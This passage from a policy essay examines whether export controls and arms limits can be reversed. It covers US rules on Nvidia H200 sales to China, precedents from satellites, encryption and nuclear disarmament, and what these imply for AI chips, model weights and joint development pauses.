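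In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, which is older than the company's Blackwell chips but far stronger than the H20. On January 15, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The testing takes place in the United States, so chips from Taiwan enter the country on their way to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them.

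Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then Beijing was the obstacle. Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and that they should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November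 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October 25, but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

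The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s, because at late-2025 prices that sum would buy only about 60,000 to 100,000. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stored chips as sales, or Reuters's sources may have been wrong about the number. Either way, the American approval led to much less trade than the licences allowed.

Chinese laboratories could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries' data centres. BIS issued a rule to restrict this in the same week as Nvidia's announcement. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Sellers now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power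 to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, counted across linked sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

This tightening also leaves earlier arrangements to deal with, because operators had already built data centres and signed Chinese tenants. The operators have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's statements about the legal status of those arrangements contestable.

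### Nvidia's share before and after

Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He was arguing against them, but nobody seriously disputes that Nvidia dominated. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% by 2025 and forecast that Nvidia's share would collapse in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research firm IDC counted chips shipped in the first half of 2026 and found a smaller decline, as TechNode reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

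| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC |
| All of 2026, forecast | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein |

By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in those six months, 44% or about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. That gain equals at most about half of Nvidia's decline, and smaller Chinese companies took some of the rest. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year before.

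According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%. Kessler testified that almost no H200s had arrived by July, so most of the 678,000 chips were probably weaker ones that need no licence, or ones that came through intermediaries. Nvidia may therefore have kept a third of the units but a much smaller share of the advanced computing power.

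### Did the controls create the competitors?

Huang argues that the controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. If he is right, a temporary restriction has given the United States a permanent rival. Supporters of the controls answer that China was going to build its own chips anyway, and that the restrictions keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power in the meantime.

Supporters of the controls are right that China was trying to make its own chips before the controls began. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, and its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. But the plans were falling short, and the research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China produced only about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020. Chinese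 internet companies had little reason to buy an untested local product while they could buy Nvidia's. The American controls gave Huawei their orders, which are what a young chipmaker needs most, because engineers improve a chip and its software by fixing what goes wrong for customers. Beijing also put in more money after the controls began. The third round of its fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, roughly as much as the first two together.

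Earlier American restrictions make the two accounts harder to separate. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm that had broken an agreement over sanctions violations. ZTE had to halt its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has argued that this episode did much to convince Chinese leaders that they could not depend on American suppliers. If he is right, the push for self-sufficiency began before the AI chip controls but was still partly a response to American export policy, including a ban that lasted only three months.

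There is good evidence that the controls still limit Chinese companies' access to the chips they want. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier, and servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules permit, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Companies would not pay such prices if a local product met their needs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese suppliers had taken more than half the market while Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models.

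It is harder to tell how much this shortage has slowed Chinese laboratories. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the leading closed models in early December. But Chinese developers had rented foreign chips, bought smuggled ones and, by American accounts, copied the outputs of American models, so the lag does not show how much well-enforced controls would slow them. Analysts also disagree about how good Chinese chips are. Some told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips are roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, while Reuters reported that Chinese chips had yet to match it.

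The two sides are mostly describing different periods. A chip shortage slows a laboratory this year, while a protected home market strengthens Huawei over five or ten years. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributed the Chinese suppliers' growth to both geopolitics and Beijing's drive for self-reliance, and the evidence does not allow us to separate the two more precisely. Without any controls, Nvidia would probably still have lost some of its 95% share, but it is unlikely to have lost most of it in four years.

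BIS can change its rules quickly, which also makes the earlier market less likely to return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Nvidia chip is worth 30 a year more to a Chinese company than a Huawei chip, and that losing its supply would cost the company 100 in rewritten software and idle engineers. Buying from Nvidia makes sense only if the chance of being cut off in a given year is below 30%. Washington banned, readmitted and then taxed the H20 within five months, so a buyer would not assume that the next permission will last.

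Chinese companies have nevertheless kept ordering, so either they think the risk is lower or they value the chips more highly. The calculation fits Beijing's behaviour better, because a cut-off would hit all of China's AI companies at once, and no single company has to consider that combined harm when it places an order.

### Satellites

Critics of chip controls cite commercial satellites most often as a precedent. In 1995 and 1996, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. A congressional committee concluded that the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped Chinese engineers understand the failures and so improve their rockets. Congress responded by moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's US Munitions List, which covers weapons. From March 1999, satellite parts and many technical conversations with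 foreign customers and insurers needed the same kind of approval as missile parts.

By the most quoted figures, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to about 50% by the mid-2000s. Measured by revenue, it fell from roughly 63% to about 42%. European companies gained most. Alcatel, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, roughly doubled its share, from about 10% to more than 20%. It sold satellites that it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. China also developed its own large communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela.

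How much of this the rules caused is disputed. The telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 cut orders for everyone, and European manufacturers had just merged into stronger companies with government support. A 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force estimated that the rules cost American companies about $600 million a year in lost sales. That is a substantial sum for a parts supplier but small for an industry that earned most of its money from the American government. The estimates came from the companies, which wanted the rules changed. The rules probably sped up the decline, since they gave customers a new reason to avoid American parts and foreign companies used that reason in their advertising, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the slump.

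Most commercial satellites took more than fifteen years to return to the Commerce Department's list, because Congress had written their removal into law and no agency could undo it. In January 2013 Congress passed a law that let the president move them back, and they returned in November 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China stayed.

The earlier market did not return. European and Chinese manufacturers kept operating, and then annual orders for large communications satellites fell below ten in 2017. American companies now build most of the world's satellites by number, but mainly because SpaceX makes thousands for its own Starlink internet service. No one can say what the 2014 reform would have achieved in a steady market.

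### Encryption

Encryption software had the opposite outcome. Until 1996 it too was on the munitions list, and American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, too few to be secure. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in eight days with spare computers at his institute. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for foreigners.

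In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. From January 2000 companies could export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review. By then foreign supply had grown, and a 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

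Unlike the satellite makers, American software companies kept their lead. They already made the browsers and operating systems used worldwide, and once the rules allowed it, they added strong encryption to products customers already had. A foreign company with a better encryption tool could not use it to replace Windows. The encryption controls also restricted one feature of a product, while the chip controls restrict the product itself.

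Strong encryption then became part of nearly every phone, bank and website. A government could put the old limits back into law, but nobody could remove the software already in use, so the relaxation of 1996 to 2000 is about as close to irreversible as any change in export policy has been. Many programs also still supported the weak export-grade keys long after the rules had changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make browsers and websites use those keys, and about a tenth of the million most visited websites were vulnerable.

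### CoCom and its successor

One country's export controls work poorly if its allies sell the same goods. During the Cold War the United States and its allies dealt with this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. They agreed on common lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Companies sometimes evaded the controls, as when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union in the early 1980s with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But the veto gave Washington influence over what its allies sold.

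CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They went on applying the old lists individually until its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996. Wassenaar members agree on control lists and report certain sales to one another, but each government decides what to license, and no other member can veto a sale. American negotiators had wanted a stronger arrangement, but several allies refused.

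Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The control lists change only by consensus, so after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 Russia could block new controls aimed partly at itself. The United States and like-minded governments have since worked around the arrangement by adopting matching national rules. The United States had to negotiate the chip controls separately, in 2022 and 2023, with the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines. Both agreed to restrict some exports, but on their own terms and some months after the American rules.

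Ending CoCom took one decision, but nobody has rebuilt it in the more than thirty years since, even though the United States clearly wants allied controls again. The allies accepted a veto over their trade because they shared an enemy and depended on American protection. When the United States tightened its chip controls in 2022, many of the same countries were selling a great deal to China and did not want to give Washington that power again.

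### The rule comes back, the investment stays

BIS can reverse its own part of a chip control in a day, unless Congress writes the control into law, as it did with satellites. But Huawei has already paid for its chip designs, and Chinese companies have trained engineers and rewritten software to suit them. Cancelling the American rule would not undo this work or recover the money spent on it. It also would not make Huawei stop producing, because a company that has already developed its products gains by selling them at any price above the cost of making more.

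Some trade could return quickly. Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is strong, and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are nearly as many Nvidia chips as IDC counted in half a year of sales. But Beijing now decides whether to let them in, a policy it did not have in 2022. If it relented, Nvidia might win back a good part of the market, especially for training. A share close to 95% would also require Huawei and ten smaller suppliers to fail, and Beijing has spent hundreds of billions of yuan to prevent that.

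## Can a weapon that has spread be taken back, and can a country that gave it up rebuild it?

Governments use export controls to slow the spread of a technology. De-proliferation, the removal or surrender of a weapon or weapons capability that a state already has, is harder. Most experience with it comes from nuclear weapons. That experience raises the questions of whether the weapon itself can be taken back and whether the country that gave it up could rebuild it, and both would also arise with AI.

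*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) assesses disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. It rejects the dictionary meaning of "irreversible" because no disarmament would qualify: a state that wants nuclear weapons badly enough can always try to build them again. It describes five levels of disarmament, each of which includes the ones before it. The right-hand column below shows what a state at each level would have to do to rearm.

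| Level | What the state does | What rearming would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes its warheads apart and stops making material for new ones | Putting stored parts back together |
| 2 | Also destroys the pits, the metal cores of the warheads | Making new pits from its remaining uranium or plutonium |
| 3 | Also destroys that stock and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear plants | Making new material under the eyes of inspectors |
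| 4 | Also closes the plants that can make such material | Building new plants first |
| 5 | Also closes every other nuclear facility, including power reactors | Building a nuclear industry from nothing |

The levels are based on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. It comes from enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, or from reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A state that demolished its warhead assembly plant but kept its plutonium could rebuild the plant fairly easily, perhaps without anyone noticing, while a state with an assembly plant but no fissile material would have much more to build.

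By this measure, American disarmament since the Cold War has been shallow. The United States took apart 11,638 warheads between 1994 and 2020, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2023* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2023), but it kept thousands of their plutonium pits in storage in Texas. In 2000 it agreed with Russia that each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. Two years later the United States stopped building its disposal plant, and its nuclear weapons agency proposed using the site to make new pits.

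Uranium is easier to deal with, because workers can blend it with less enriched uranium until it is useful only as reactor fuel. Russia did this with 500 tonnes between 1993 and 2013 and sold the result to American power companies. Russia could still build bombs, because it kept its enrichment plants and plenty of other weapons uranium, but it would have to enrich the blended uranium again to use it in weapons.

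Some disarmament steps are much easier to take than to undo. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear security, to disable warheads with steel wire. A modern warhead's pit is a hollow sphere with a tiny tube leading into it. Technicians could push wire through the tube until a tangle filled the sphere, leaving the warhead unable to explode. In principle, they could treat thousands of warheads in a few weeks. To undo this, they would have to dismantle each warhead, cut open the pit, remove the wire and remake the pit.

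### What keeps a weapons programme alive

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, looks beyond fissile material to everything else a weapons programme depends on. He groups this into materials, competencies (what people know how to do), meanings (what a society believes the weapons are for) and institutions. These hold together only while somebody pays for them, trains recruits and persuades politicians. In what Ritchie calls weak decline, the system is unused but its parts remain, so a restart can be fairly simple. In strong decline, the experts have gone and the equipment has been lost or broken up, so a restart is closer to inventing the system again.

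He also separates capacity from intent. Japan has several tonnes of separated plutonium and builds its own space rockets, yet it has no nuclear weapons because its governments have not wanted them. Cliff and colleagues measured only capacity and left the politics to a companion study.

Ritchie's evidence comes mostly from the United States, which lost part of its capacity in the 1990s without meaning to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and ambitious officers saw less of a career in them. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the pits, had already stopped production in 1989 after FBI agents raided it over environmental offences. Los Alamos did not produce a certified replacement pit until 2007. An urgent effort would have taken less than eighteen years, but the country had thousands of warheads and old pits and was not in a hurry.

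America's ability to test nuclear weapons declined even though the government had a plan to preserve it. The last American test was in September 1992. A year later President Clinton ordered the Energy Department to stay able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. The laboratories ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff they could call back. Even so, John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that "there is essentially no test readiness". A 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet Clinton's deadline. The test teams had dispersed, and most of their equipment had fallen into disuse.

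Veterans of a programme have an incentive to say that it needs more money, and the Energy Department was more optimistic in 2017. It estimated that a simple test, with some of the usual rules waived, would take six to ten months, but it allowed five years for a test that developed a new capability. The ability to set off a bomb seems to have lasted much better than the ability to learn from the explosion.

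### South Africa, Ukraine and North Korea

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it (Möser 2025, *Disarmament dividend*). It had six bombs and parts for a seventh, each designed to hold about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the dismantling early in 1990. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. By September 1991 workers had taken the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed the design documents. International inspectors then had to reconstruct what had happened from operating records and the remaining equipment.

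South Africa also closed its enrichment plants but kept the uranium. According to Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, inspectors monitor the stock, and the country retains the right to enrich more. Press reports in 2015 put the stock at about 220 kilograms, enough for four bombs of the old design. That puts South Africa only a little above level two, yet no government there has tried to rebuild the weapons in more than thirty years. The war in Angola, which had made white leaders fear a Soviet-backed attack, ended at about the same time as the programme, and apartheid ended soon afterwards. Pretorius thinks that costs and norms have kept later governments from rebuilding the weapons.

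Ukraine had far more weapons but less ability to make them. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, roughly 1,900 of its long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with at least 2,600 shorter-range ones. Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had built some of the missiles and might eventually have found a way around the codes. But Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium, separating plutonium or building warheads, so it would have had trouble maintaining the arsenal as it aged.

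Ukraine had sent its shorter-range warheads to Russia by May 1992 and the rest by June 1996. In return it got fuel for its power stations, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in December 1994 to respect its borders. The United States paid to destroy missile silos and bombers. It also helped fund a science centre in Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian projects, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. In 2012 Ukraine sent away the last of its own highly enriched uranium, which had been in research institutes.

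Russia broke its promise to Ukraine by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership for its protection, but quickly added that it was not building nuclear weapons. Estimates of how long Ukraine would need to build one range from months, for a crude device made with plutonium from used reactor fuel, to many years. Ukraine has had much more reason to want a bomb than South Africa has had since 1990, but it has less of what it would need to make one. It cannot undo the transfer of its warheads, because Russia has no reason to send them back.

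North Korea kept its plants and its experts. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear site at Yongbyon, which had a small reactor for making plutonium and a reprocessing plant. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in the country, sealed in canisters and monitored by inspectors. The freeze lasted until December 2002, when North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor about two months later, and during 2003 it reprocessed the rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

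The second attempt went further. North Korea shut the site down again in July 2007, and from November American technicians helped to disable parts of it. Engineers blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras in June 2008. Cliff and colleagues note that the disablement was designed to delay a restart by only about a year. North Korea ended its cooperation in April 2009 and announced in November that it had reprocessed another load of fuel. The reactor stayed off for longer because nobody hurried to restart it. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite pictures showed steam by the end of August. Instead of rebuilding the tower, the engineers brought in cooling water from the river through new pipes.

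By then North Korea had shown visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant at the same site, which gave it a second way to make bombs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

The freeze still achieved something. In 1994 North Korea was also building two much larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They deteriorated during the eight years of the freeze, and North Korea never finished them, though it could easily restart the working plant, where the staff had stayed on.

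What happens to a country after it disarms can also affect whether others are willing to do the same. Libya gave up its nuclear equipment in 2003 without having built a bomb, and in 2011 rebels with NATO's support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. When American officials proposed a "Libyan model" in 2018, North Korea reacted with hostility and linked Gaddafi's fall to his disarmament, as Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction* recounts. North Korea had already tested a bomb in 2006, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain its nuclear programme, but it gave the North Korean government a strong argument for keeping it.

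### Skill that nobody wrote down

North Korea's staff stayed close to their equipment, so the freezes never tested how long their skill would last without it. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if bomb design stopped and no new generation learned it, the bomb would, with some qualifications, have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent it.

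The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* tells this history. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Copying the bomb still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, so missing skill was not the only cause of the delay. Britain is a better test. Several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, yet its copy also took longer than the original and came out significantly different.

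An American experiment gives some evidence on the other side. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public information. After roughly two and a half years, they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably have worked. But the physicists never had to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's examples are mostly about engineering and manufacture. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

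Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. Making it is the best-known example of a skill that a weapons programme lost and had to learn again. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped, and later dismantled all but a small pilot line. In 2000 the government began a programme to extend the warhead's life and needed more of the material. By then few records of the process existed, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

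The agency in charge built a new plant, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was due that September but was finished a year later. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas staffed and ready during the delay.

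Los Alamos later explained part of what had gone wrong. One ingredient of the original Fogbank had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the modern process removed it. The original workers could not have passed this on, because they had not known that the impurity mattered.

The agency planned for the risk because the skill had gone, but GAO found that it then failed to follow its plan, for instance by running the pilot line less than it had intended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit had shown a badly run programme, not a lack of expertise, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* quoted a spokesman who denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. But an internal review of an earlier warhead had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

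The loss was also affordable. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the agency expected the W76 programme to cost, although it did not include the price of the new plant. The government had a budget, a pilot line and old samples for comparison, and it relearned how to make Fogbank. Tacit knowledge can fade within twenty years and takes time to recover, but losing it is unlikely to stop a rich and determined state from rebuilding a weapon.

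### Uranium that went abroad

The longest effort to take back nuclear material involved uranium that governments had deliberately supplied. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with the world. The United States, and then the Soviet Union, supplied dozens of countries with small research reactors. At first the Americans exported fuel that was unusable in bombs. But scientists wanted more intense radiation, and by the 1960s many reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, some of it above 90%, which is weapons grade.

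To take back the highly enriched reactor fuel it had supplied, the United States needed a replacement and somewhere to store the old fuel. In 1978 it began developing a denser fuel that would let the same reactors run on low-enriched uranium. It stopped accepting most of the old fuel in 1988, and when officials wanted to start again in the 1990s, South Carolina, where the fuel would be stored, sued to keep it out. Regular shipments resumed only in 1996.

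In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that about 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium remained abroad and that it could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms. Most of the rest was probably in European reactors and fuel plants, but the United States had sold or lent it under agreements that did not require the recipients to send regular inventories.

By the early 2020s American officials had removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from 48 countries and Taiwan. That total includes Soviet-supplied material and other stocks from outside Eisenhower's programme. In 2011 officials did not expect to bring back about 12,400 kilograms of the American uranium, most of it in allied countries such as France and Germany. Iran received about five kilograms for a reactor in Tehran before its 1979 revolution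 and is not known to have returned it. In the 1970s two fuel rods, too weakly enriched for a bomb, disappeared from a reactor in Kinshasa. Italian police seized one from the Mafia in 1998, and the other is still missing.

No programme could take back what people had learned. The United States trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers between the 1950s and 1974. That year, India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

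### Chips, weights and skill

Chips are the AI input most like reactor fuel. Inspectors could count them, a few factories make the best ones, and owners have to replace them. Large cloud companies write off their AI servers over five or six years. Many chips run for longer, but a company without new supplies would fall further behind every year. This makes chips an easier problem than uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years. Even if a government failed to recover exported chips, much of the problem would go away with time.

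Exported AI chips would be much harder to recover than reactor fuel. The fuel went to a few hundred sites, whereas Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China alone in half a year. Reactor operators also cooperated because they could continue their research with low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used to make a bomb. There is no equivalent chip that does ordinary work well but cannot train a dangerous model. The slower chips that Nvidia designed for China were an attempt at one, but a laboratory can make up for the lower speed by buying more. Taking chips back also would not remove the models already trained on them, just as closing the reactor at Yongbyon did not remove the plutonium in its used fuel.

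The nuclear comparison fails most clearly for model weights. A state that hands over a warhead no longer has it, but published weights stay with everyone who has downloaded them, and there is no equivalent of blending down enriched uranium. The same is true of published training methods. Disarmament at level one means taking apart every warhead. A government could not achieve even the equivalent of that with a published model, so it would have to act on the hardware instead.

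AI skill could still fade if enough of it is tacit, and some evidence suggests that it is. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025, Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than $100 million to join, although it already had the chips, the money and access to every published paper. Part of what it wanted may have been trade secrets, which, unlike tacit knowledge, someone can write down and leak.

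The strongest evidence against this view is how cheap it has become to copy older work. In July 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019, in 24 hours for $672, using a small program that he published. His copy was far quicker and cheaper to make than the original, mainly because chips and software had improved, whereas the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to copy the atomic bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and the leading companies no longer publish their full methods, so this shows only that skill in AI gets written down, in text or code, within a few years.

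Software development also leaves better records than manufacturing. The Fogbank workers depended on an impurity they did not know about. A company that saves its training code, data and settings also saves any accidental details that made training work, so its engineers can repeat the process without understanding why it works. They would still need compatible chips, and large training runs involve many repairs and judgment calls, but they would start with far more information than Oak Ridge had in 2000.

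Models now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, which further weakens the argument that the skill to build AI could be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge being held by people and lost when they die. A model that has learned to write good training code holds that skill in its weights, including parts that nobody has put into words, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. If the model is open, a country could dismiss all its AI researchers and still have a competent assistant for their successors. The model would lack the newest methods, however, because it learned only from what existed when it was trained.

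People may lose skills when they rely on AI for them. Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and nobody has shown the same effect in AI researchers. If it holds for them, a company that loses access to a closed model after years of relying on it could struggle to return to its old way of working.

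Chipmaking is more likely to depend on tacit knowledge. Nvidia's supplier TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 with its own designs, money and experience. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. If a country let its most advanced chip plants close for twenty years, it would probably have to relearn much of the work on the factory floor.

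## Can a joint pause or limit be ended, and can it be rebuilt afterwards?

A joint limit can start only when all the parties agree to it, and any one of them can end it by no longer keeping to it. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear bombs alone. In March 2023 an open letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. Any of them could have done so alone, but its rivals would have carried on.

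A table of invented payoffs shows the problem. Two states, A and B, each decide every year whether to limit a dangerous technology or race to develop it. The first number in each cell is A's gain for the year, and the second is B's.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do better if both limit than if both race, but neither can bring that about alone. If A starts limiting while B is still racing, A's yearly gain drops from 1 to 0. Once both are limiting, either can start racing on its own and gain 4 a year until the other responds.

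The prospect of that response can keep both states within a limit. Suppose each state looks five years ahead, and a state that breaks the limit has one year before the other catches up. If both keep to the limit, each gets 15. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each of the next four, for a total of 8, and the other gets 4. If both race from the start, each gets 5. With these payoffs, a state should keep to the limit if it thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to do the same. If catching up takes three years, the state that breaks the limit gets 14 and the other gets 2, so the threshold rises to 75%. If it takes four years, breaking the limit is worth 17, so a state does better by breaking it even if it is certain the other will keep to it.

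Two states with identical interests can end up either limiting or racing, depending on how confident each is that the other will keep to the limit. After ten quiet years each may be 90% sure, and the limit holds. A breach might cut that confidence to 30%, and the limit then does not come back even though both states would still prefer it. This is a form of hysteresis in which the lasting effect is distrust.

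A joint limit is less likely to last when it has more parties. If each party has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and one departure ends the limit, a limit between two parties has a 36% chance of lasting ten years. With five parties, the chance is 8%.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in early November 1958, while their diplomats negotiated a ban in Geneva. The three countries had no signed agreement and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

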